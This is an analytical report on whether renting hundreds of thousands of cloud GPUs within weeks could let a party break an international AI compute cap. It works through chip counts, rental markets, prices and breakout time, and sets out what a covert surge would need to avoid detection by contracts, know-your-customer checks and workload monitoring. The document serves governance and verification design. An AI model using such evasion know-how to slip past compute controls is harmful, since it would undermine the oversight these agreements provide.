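# Surge renting of cloud GPUs as a fast route to a frontier AI training run

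## What surge renting is and why it matters for a compute cap

Surge renting means renting a very large number of AI chips from cloud companies at short notice. Because the chips are already running, the renter can train an AI model without first building a data center. Renting chips is common at small scale, and leading AI companies do it at large scale under long contracts. It is much less clear whether anyone could do it at the largest scale within weeks. The answer matters most for proposals to limit AI training by international agreement, because a limit would do little if a party could break it faster than the others could react.

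### Training runs, chips and the companies that rent them out

Training is the long computation that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Most of the arithmetic in both can run in parallel, and accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for that. Ordinary processors do it far less effectively, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about advanced AI, explains. Training and inference also use the same chips, a fact that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes in its economic model of an AI pause. The accelerators that serve a chatbot today could therefore be used for training.

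The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A frontier-scale run is about as large as the largest known at the time, and the reference case here is 5e26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, does this by comparing each chip's data-sheet speed with that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of data-sheet speeds. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization (MFU), and a run with lower utilization needs more chips or more time.

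AI developers often rent computing capacity because a large data center costs so much up front, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI relies on rented capacity, which in 2026 came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The biggest sellers are the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* also counts Meta as a hyperscaler, although it describes Meta as having used its machines mainly for itself. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mainly rent out accelerators. Resellers lease capacity from an owner and rent it on, usually in smaller pieces or for shorter periods. Customers can rent on-demand capacity by the hour at a posted price, with no long commitment. They can also buy capacity by the hour on a spot market, but the provider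 may take it back at short notice.

### Compute caps

A compute cap is an agreed or legal upper limit on the computation used to train a model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made an early proposal for a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the idea into a draft agreement led by the United States and China. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. It would not restrict smaller runs.

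Governments have so far adopted compute thresholds that are weaker than a cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties such as reporting but may continue training, whereas a cap would forbid the run. Caps remain proposals, but in July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

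How much surge renting matters depends on how tightly an agreement controls chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips inside them. A violator could then rent very little compute unobserved. A looser agreement might limit the size of training runs but leave the world's accelerators in commercial clouds, where customers could still rent them. Surge renting is mainly a problem for looser agreements, which are presumably also easier to sign.

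### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* defines it as the time a country with an existing enrichment plant would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. In the Washington Institute's 2015 fact sheet *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a former inspection official puts that amount at about 27 kilograms. Breakout time excludes building the plant, so it depends on how many centrifuges the country has and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them.

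The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both its centrifuges and its stockpile of enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran had been running more than 10,000 centrifuges of its basic type. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them for ten years. It also capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas for fifteen years, which is not nearly enough for one weapon.

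Under a compute cap, breakout time is the time from the decision to break the cap to a finished model above it. *AI breakout time*, an essay that appeared in September 2026, instead uses the phrase for the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, and recommends a target of at least two to three years. That definition is closer to what people fear, but the time is very hard to estimate because, as the essay stresses, each stronger model speeds up work on its successor. Breakout time in the narrower sense does not measure whether the finished model is dangerous, but one can work it out from chips, hours and contracts. In this sense, a rentable accelerator is like a centrifuge that is already spinning, because it is installed and ready to use. An agreement that restricts only the finished models and leaves the accelerators in place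 lacks an equivalent of the Iran deal's limits on centrifuges.

Gan's model illustrates why the length of the breakout matters. Two countries pause AI development, and one of them, six months behind, secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if the time to detect the breach plus the time to restart its own program is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Gan does not model renting, and the inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements. Still, a successful surge is one way a follower could suddenly match the leader's computing power, after the agreement's monitoring schedule had been set on the assumption that it had less.

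### Renting compared with building

Suppose that two parties decide on the same day to break a cap, and that each needs 100,000 H100s for eight weeks.

One party builds its own data center. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the typical construction time for a data center of this class. Elon Musk's company xAI was much faster, completing Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The builder would have a model after about 25 weeks at xAI's pace, and after 60 to 112 weeks at the typical pace. The other party rents the same number of chips and has them working within three weeks, so its model is ready in week 11. Renting saves time only before the run starts, because the training itself takes just as long.

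If the other governments need four weeks to act on an alarm, the renter has to escape notice for seven weeks, while the builder has to escape notice for at least 21 weeks with a construction site in plain view. Cooling equipment makes large sites easy to find in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the sites Epoch tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites a US average wait of four years for power, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell.

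The example's weak point is the three weeks, which is an assumption. Epoch AI puts the lead time for renting at about zero, but only for spending below $30 million. Its examples, from around mid-2025, are modest. Amazon's cloud initially let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, and Google's let them reserve up to 1,024 TPUs. Roughly a thousand chips for two months is enough for a run of about 1e24 FLOP. If nobody monitored the chips, a well-funded but otherwise ordinary cloud customer could therefore reach the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, though the reference case is 500 times larger.

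Epoch AI finds that major labs increasingly buy GPUs when they need tens of thousands of them, and that a purchase takes roughly half a year. xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud for its Grok 3 model before deciding that acquiring the hardware itself would be faster. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 older Nvidia chips. This shows that a cloud company can host another company's frontier run, but not that a new customer could have obtained the cluster within three weeks of asking.

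### What counts as surge renting

Unlike building new capacity, surge renting only changes who uses existing capacity. Three other ways of getting accelerators are easier to confuse with surge renting than building is.

Surge renting leaves every chip where it was, whereas a smuggler has to move chips to a place where the rules forbid them, then house, power and connect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that count the chips in a data center and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. These measures would not detect a surge, because no chips move. Only a check on what the chips were computing would reveal it, and the paper treats that as a separate and harder task.

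Stockpiling means buying accelerators well before the decision to break a cap and keeping them, idle or in some permitted use, until then. It could make a breakout even shorter than renting would, since the chips are available on the first day. But the stockpiler pays for everything in advance, and others could notice the purchases before any breach begins.

Surge renting is most similar to leasing compute abroad for years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent data center capacity in other jurisdictions to get around controls that depend on where chips are. That warning applies to both short and long leases. A long lease is usually an offtake contract, in which the tenant leases a large cluster for several years and generally pays for it whether or not it uses the chips. This gives the other parties to a compute cap agreement years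 to ask what the cluster is for, rather than the weeks they would have in a surge.

A lab that owns most of the accelerators for a run and rents the rest is not surge renting under this definition, because the rented chips would not be enough for a frontier-scale run by themselves. The effect on a cap may be the same, though, and the lab would need to rent far fewer chips than a renter who owns none. However, any agreement with monitoring would probably start with the known clusters of known labs, which would make such a lab's run harder to hide.

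Paying another tenant to give up its lease counts as surge renting if the cluster is already running and the handover takes only weeks. The original lease can be for several years, since the relevant date is when the new user gets the chips. Taking over a lease on a cluster still under construction does not count, because the buyer has only taken another company's place in the queue.

### The argument in five premises

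The case for surge renting as a fast way past a compute cap can now take a more exact form:

1. Enough accelerators are available at short notice. They may be unsold capacity, meaning working chips that no customer has under contract, or reallocatable capacity, meaning chips in use or under contract that their owner or tenant could hand over.
2. These accelerators can train one model together. Either they form a contiguous cluster, at one site and on a network fast enough for the purpose, or the renter can make do with low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates only rarely.
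3. The work fits into weeks, including the contracts, the setting up and the training.
4. The renter can pay, and the sellers accept it as a customer. That may include passing a know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who the customer is and who stands behind it.
5. Nobody who could stop the run notices it in time. Warning might come from the contracts or from workload classification, which means inferring from technical data whether a customer is training a model, serving one or doing something else.

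A covert surge needs all five premises to hold, but an open surge needs only the first four, since a state that has announced its withdrawal from an agreement has nothing to hide. An open surge would still be difficult. Sellers would know exactly what they were selling and to whom, and their governments could forbid the sale, so much of the difficulty shifts to the fourth premise.

The premises also conflict with one another. A renter who splits the order among twenty sellers may find more chips and attract less attention, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement might well spread its training over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. But the chips would then sit on separate networks, which makes the second premise harder to meet. A single order for one huge site avoids that problem but leaves very few possible sellers, all of whom will want to know who the customer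 is. The same renter, with the same set of chips, therefore has to satisfy all the premises together.

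## How many accelerators a frontier run needs, and for how long

The first premise says that enough accelerators are available at short notice. How many are enough is mostly arithmetic, because the size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × time

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, uses this formula to work out the size of past runs from the hardware that developers report. A renter would instead fix the size of the run and the deadline, then solve for the number of chips.

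The reference case of 5e26 FLOP is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. An H100 can do at most 9.89e14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Epoch puts the typical utilization of large runs at 30 to 50%. At 40%, one H100 does about 1.4e18 useful operations per hour, so the run takes about 351 million chip-hours.

| Size of run | H100-hours | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 60 days | H100s for 90 days | Rent at $3 an hour | Power, 60-day run |
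|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 70 million | 98,000 | 49,000 | 33,000 | $0.21 billion | 70 MW |
| 5e26 FLOP | 351 million | 488,000 | 244,000 | 163,000 | $1.05 billion | 340 MW |
| 2.5e27 FLOP | 1.76 billion | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 813,000 | $5.3 billion | 1,700 MW |

The last row is an extrapolation to one year after Grok 4, assuming the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year.

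The hourly price is a working assumption, not a quote from the late-2026 market. It is the top of the range that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed for recent training runs, and rental prices fluctuate considerably. Each extra dollar per hour adds $351 million to the cost of the reference run. In this calculation, the number of days doesn't affect the total rent, because halving the time requires twice as many chips. The larger order is much harder to fill, however.

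The table uses 1.4 kW per H100. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying the chip's own 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. Epoch assumed larger overheads when it estimated the electricity that went into Grok 4, which would give 1.7 kW per H100 at peak. At 1.7 kW, the 60-day run would draw about 420 MW.

AI developers are in less of a hurry than surge renters. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of up to about nine months can make economic sense. A lab that spreads its run over six months needs a sixth of the chips it would need to finish in one. A surge renter needs more chips because it trains faster, but it can return them as soon as training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000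 GPUs to train can then run on a cluster of only a few.

### How firm the count is

Epoch separately estimated Grok 4's chip time at 246 million H100-hours, 30% less than the formula gives. For both estimates to be right, xAI's chips would have had to reach 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the typical range. Perhaps xAI did some of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, or one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. With 246 million hours, the 60-day order falls from 244,000 chips to 171,000.

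Utilization matters about as much. At 50% utilization, the renter needs 195,000 H100s for 60 days, and at 30%, 325,000. A team that has just moved onto an unfamiliar cluster should probably plan for 30%, and splitting the run between sites would lower utilization further. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 15%, the renter would need 650,000 H100s.

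Newer chips reduce the number needed. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does about 2.25e15 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times as many as an H100. At the same utilization, 107,000 B200s could finish the reference run in 60 days. The cluster would be smaller and have fewer connections, but each chip draws more power and rents for more, and the order would be just as large in H100-equivalents.

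An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If utilization held at 40%, a 60-day run in 8-bit would need 122,000 H100s, or about 54,000 B200s. In practice the reduction is smaller, because developers usually keep the more delicate parts of the calculation at higher precision. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak for the H800 that is only about 1.5 times its 16-bit peak, and in their sample of Chinese models they found just one, MiniMax-M2, whose developer reported training in 8-bit. A renter with good engineers might count on 8-bit training, but it would be another risk for a renter who has never done it at scale.

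### The size of the frontier in 2026

Grok 4 was already the largest known training run in September 2025, when the forecasting question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened. The question was whether anyone would reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. An undated Epoch AI summary that links to July 2026 data still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states only that the largest runs probably used more than 1e26 FLOP.

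Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published training compute figures for the closed models of 2026, so the best available guide is the trend. Epoch's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, and Epoch's summary gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six. One year of such growth from Grok 4 would give roughly 2e27 to 3e27 FLOP.

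The hardware for a run of that size exists. According to Epoch, the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could complete the extrapolated 2.5e27 FLOP in about 49 days and the reference run in about 10 days. This doesn't show that anyone has trained a model with 2.5e27 FLOP.

The trend may also not hold. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025), yet GPT-5 was the better model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Epoch expected this gap to be temporary and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good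 training data could have made that prediction wrong.

Even published estimates of the same run can differ widely. Epoch AI's list of large models put GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, estimated from its benchmark scores. Epoch's separate study of OpenAI's spending estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP, or two to nine times the first figure. Epoch considered its evidence on the cluster and the duration better than its evidence on FLOP. The second digit of any number in this field, including 5e26, is unlikely to be meaningful.

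Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of leading labs' computing capacity at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The 60-day reference run would need the equivalent of 14% of OpenAI's capacity at that date, or 40% of SpaceXAI's. The 30-day version would need more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2024, about 386,000 H100-equivalents. A surge renter would have to assemble within weeks a fleet that would have been among the world's largest that year.

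### The final run and the experiments before it

All these figures are for the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers spend far more on the work that leads up to it, such as trying out methods at small scale, generating training data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, by their estimate, and the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

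If the reference run were a tenth of the total compute, a renter starting from nothing would need 3.5 billion chip-hours, or 2.4 million H100s for 60 days. Even with that many chips, a newcomer to frontier training couldn't reach the frontier through a short surge, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

An established lab, by contrast, may already have a tested recipe when it decides to break the cap. Breakout time as defined here starts with that decision, so earlier experiments do not count. Those experiments would also be legal under an agreement that limits only the size of training runs, as long as each stayed below the limit. Barnett's plan for restraining AI, which builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would close this gap by restricting some research as well. He thinks governments would need such restrictions to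 hold AI back for more than a few months.

Published papers, rumors and the outputs of leading models all help a newcomer avoid some experiments. If they help a lot, newcomers should be able to put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide.

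Small experiments also don't fully prepare a developer for a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in *Transformer*'s *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has observed that many new methods look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A party that has obeyed a cap for two years would have tested its methods only below the limit. If it then trained a model a hundred times larger, it would risk a billion dollars of rent, and discovery, on the assumption that its small-scale results would hold. A sensible renter would book time for at least one intermediate run, which adds little to the chip-hours but may add weeks to the schedule.

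### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A frontier model's training has two main phases, pretraining and then post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts.

Most developers put a hundred times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training until about September 2024, according to Epoch. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that it could replace roughly nine-tenths of the pretraining with no loss of performance. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods would match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the older methods.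 Epoch treats the factor of ten as a rough estimate from limited data.

A surge renter may need fewer operations, but reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because they spend much of their time running the model to produce its attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% for this phase in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, so even specialists have no settled figure. If half of the 5e26 FLOP went into pretraining at 40% utilization and the other half into reinforcement learning at 10%, the chip time would rise from 351 million to 878 million H100-hours, and the number of chips needed to finish in 60 days would rise from 244,000 to 610,000.

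Total FLOP is therefore a worse guide to the number of chips than it was when pretraining made up nearly the whole run. The table's figures suit a run that is mostly pretraining. For a 2026-style model, they are more likely too low than too high, unless the efficiency gained from 8-bit arithmetic offsets the efficiency lost in reinforcement learning.

### Matching an old frontier or passing the current one

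So far the target has been a fixed amount of computation, but a government worried about dangerous AI cares more about what a model can do. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that requires 5e26 FLOP one year requires 5e26/g FLOP the next.

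| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after one year | H100s for 60 days, after one year | H100s for 60 days, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5e26 | 122,000 | 61,000 |
| 3 times | 1.7e26 | 81,000 | 27,000 |
| 10 times | 5e25 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 60 times | 8.3e24 | 4,100 | 70 |

Every row has had supporters. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree on 3 to 4 times, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In an Epoch AI newsletter, a researcher who worked on several of the estimates gives a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and adds that this answer might change from day to day.

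The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The best-known figure of 3 times a year covers pretraining only, while most of the higher ones include some gains from post-training. Many of the higher figures also come from fitting a line through models that reached the same benchmark performance with less and less compute, often only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly reductions between 2 and 400 times from this kind of direct observation, with a median of about 10, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, the reference run, and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that monthly rate would give a 240-million-fold reduction, which is absurd. The comparison is still useful to a renter, because it suggests that around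 1e26 FLOP, or 49,000 H100s for 60 days, was enough to match Grok 4 almost as soon as it appeared, at least for a lab as skilled as OpenAI.

A deeper objection is that algorithmic progress may itself depend on larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. These were the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3e16. If this pattern holds generally, much of what looks like steady discovery results from larger runs, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress. The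 evidence is thin, however, because the largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP and the conclusions are extrapolated to 1e23.

Better data is the other likely source, especially data from a stronger model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. This route is open only to a renter who wants to match an existing model and can collect its outputs. It does little for a renter who wants to surpass every existing model, since there is no stronger model to imitate.

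To match the frontier of mid-2025, a competent lab in late 2026 might need 20,000 to 80,000 H100s for 60 days, assuming the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, the plausible middle of the range. To pass the frontier of late 2026, it might need more than a million. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Relative to this new supply, an order to pass the frontier doubles every year on current trends, while an order to match a fixed capability shrinks at least fivefold a year, even on the lowest estimate in the table.

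## Unsold capacity: what can be rented at short notice

A surge renter needs 488,000 H100s to finish the reference run in 30 days. The world has tens of millions of H100-equivalents, but nearly all of them already have a user. The first premise depends on how many chips have no user.

### Four meanings of "idle"

People call accelerators idle in four different situations, and a newcomer can normally rent them within weeks in only one.

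Unsold chips are ready to use and have no customer. A newcomer can rent them at once if the seller accepts the newcomer as a customer and they agree on a price.

Other chips are leased to tenants who have little use for them. The provider can't offer these chips to anyone else during the lease, so a newcomer has to persuade the tenant to part with them. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find chips to rent, mentions tenants who divided up their clusters and sublet parts of them. Low MFU doesn't count as underuse here, since a chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed during a training run is fully occupied.

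Chips may also have arrived but not yet have power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are online. By this measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were working if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The remaining 4 to 8 million, at least eight times the 30-day order, were waiting for servers, buildings or electricity and could not be used for training. The wait can be short where the building is ready, though. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

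Finally, new clusters that are nearly complete but not yet handed over are usually unavailable, because customers signed for them long before. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Delays don't free such clusters for other renters either. Nebius now expects some capacity from other companies' data centers in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End* (2026) reports that the underlying contracts remain in place.

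Announcements make the supply look even larger. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks publicly known clusters. On July 1, 2026, it listed 100,128 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. The total is about twenty times the number deployed. The index misses most private clusters, so these proportions may not hold worldwide.

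Late in 2025, Microsoft said it had chips that it lacked the power to run. A surge renter could not have run them either. The remark was evidence of a shortage of powered buildings, which makes it harder to rent the chips that are running.

The 2025 reports of idle data centers in China are harder to classify because a center can be idle for different reasons. A finished data center without customers is unsold capacity, and a renter could have used it if the chips and network were good enough. If a tenant was paying for the center but not using it, the renter would have had to negotiate with the tenant. A building still waiting for chips or power would have been useless to a renter.

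By the autumn of 2026, China seems to have had little unsold capacity left in its better Nvidia chips, however much it had in 2025. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting service, tracks the rents of AI servers, most of which hold eight chips. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who in early September offered up to 100,000 yuan per server per month to rent H100 servers for three months, but found none available. The highest H100 rent in SMM's index, reached later that month, was 87,000 yuan.

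### A market in three layers

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. The short-term layer consists of on-demand capacity, spot capacity and contracts of less than three months. Much of it is providers' leftover capacity, although a few companies, such as Lambda and Runpod, specialize in flexible rentals and offer a considerable amount. Providers usually post a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price goes up.

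The middle layer consists of contracts lasting three months to about three years. The customers are mostly smaller AI labs and companies with AI products, though the largest labs have also been using these contracts to supplement their main clusters.

In the long-term layer, leading AI labs sign offtake contracts for four or five years. These often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the capacity on to a lab, because the hyperscaler's excellent credit helps the neocloud borrow.

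A surge renter wants an order several times the size of a large offtake contract, for about as long as a short-term rental, and none of the layers offers this combination. The 30-day order is about as large as four or five 100-megawatt deals, measured in H100-equivalents. A neocloud that has borrowed against a five-year lease would take a serious risk by signing a two-month lease instead, because once the run ended it would still have the debt but no tenant. Lenders may be getting more flexible. CoreWeave's *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026) mentions a new $2.6 billion loan facility, the company's first for shorter customer contracts. However, "shorter" could easily mean two years, which would not help a surge renter.

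Most rentals never appear in a public listing, because buyers and sellers negotiate them privately and large neoclouds prefer to rent for at least a year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites a sample of advertised H100 prices for one week in October 2026 that contained 36 listings from 34 providers. An absence of listings therefore doesn't prove that nothing is available. SemiAnalysis is a better guide than listings because it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and has arranged some deals itself, but its account is partly anecdotal and it earns money in this market.

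The products that customers can order themselves are far too small. In mid-2025, Amazon's cloud limited reservations to 512 GPUs for up to two weeks. At that limit, the 30-day order would take more than 950 reservations at once, and the renter would have to replace all of them twice during the run. Spot capacity is no longer cheap, and the provider could take it back during the run. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market.

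Chinese lease offers are somewhat larger. SMM's *Indices trade flat across the board* reports that the largest single offer of H200s SMM had seen by September 2026 was for 256 servers, or about 2,048 chips. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so filling the 30-day order would take nearly 240 such offers. The lessor also wanted a five-year contract, and SMM warned that similar capacity in the region had run into delivery problems.

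### From surplus to shortage

Until late 2025, providers had far more unsold chips and competed on price. They wanted to keep their machines busy before newer chips reduced the machines' value, and most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis.

H100 rents were close to their low in the third quarter of 2025, which was probably the best recent time for a surge. Yet Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta* reports that Nebius sold all its available capacity that quarter and had almost sold out for the fourth. Price is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity a renter can get.

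Demand then rose sharply, mainly because people began using AI agents, which work through long tasks and need much more computation than a chatbot. At the same time, memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. By March, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 38% in five months, to $2.35.

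On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some refused to give it back. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s, less than 1/7,000 of the 30-day order. Half of the providers it asked had nothing available, and most expected no chips of that generation to come off contract.

Prices continued to rise after March. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article, reports figures from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rents.

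| What was measured | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 |
| H100 (Silicon Data) | just under $2 in January 2026 | nearly $3 in August 2026 |
| H100, completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | about $2.62 in mid-September 2026 | $2.74 in mid-October 2026 |
| H100, median advertised on-demand price (EconoTimes) | – | $3.53 in mid-October 2026 |
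| B200 (Silicon Data) | just under $5 in January 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80 in August 2026 |

These series cover different kinds of rental, so they can't be combined into a single curve. EconoTimes's figures are the weakest in the table because it doesn't name the two indices it compares. The figures differ more for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from another tracker, Ornn, showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Silicon Data's figure for B200 rent had risen by less than a fifth by August. The rent may have doubled in the following two months, but it seems more likely that the two companies track different kinds of contract.

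All the sources show that rents have risen. The working price of $3 an hour for the reference run is still reasonable, since the rent would be $0.96 billion or $1.24 billion at the two October prices. But those prices are for ordinary-sized orders. Nobody has a market price for renting 488,000 chips at once, and the failed request in China suggests that even a generous offer may not find a seller.

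### CoreWeave and Nebius in late 2026

CoreWeave, the neocloud with the most detailed public figures, had over 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September 2026, twice as much as at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio of chips to power, CoreWeave had about 1.6 million. The 30-day order would take almost a third of CoreWeave's running chips.

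CoreWeave also had over 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power, including power secured for future use, but 2.9 gigawatts of this had no running chips. The company expected to have more than 1.85 gigawatts active by the end of the year, so it planned to add about 0.15 gigawatts in the last quarter, or some 140,000 H100-equivalents. Even if CoreWeave rented all of these to one surge renter, they would fill less than a third of the order.

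CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that qualified demand was ten times the capacity the company had available through the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

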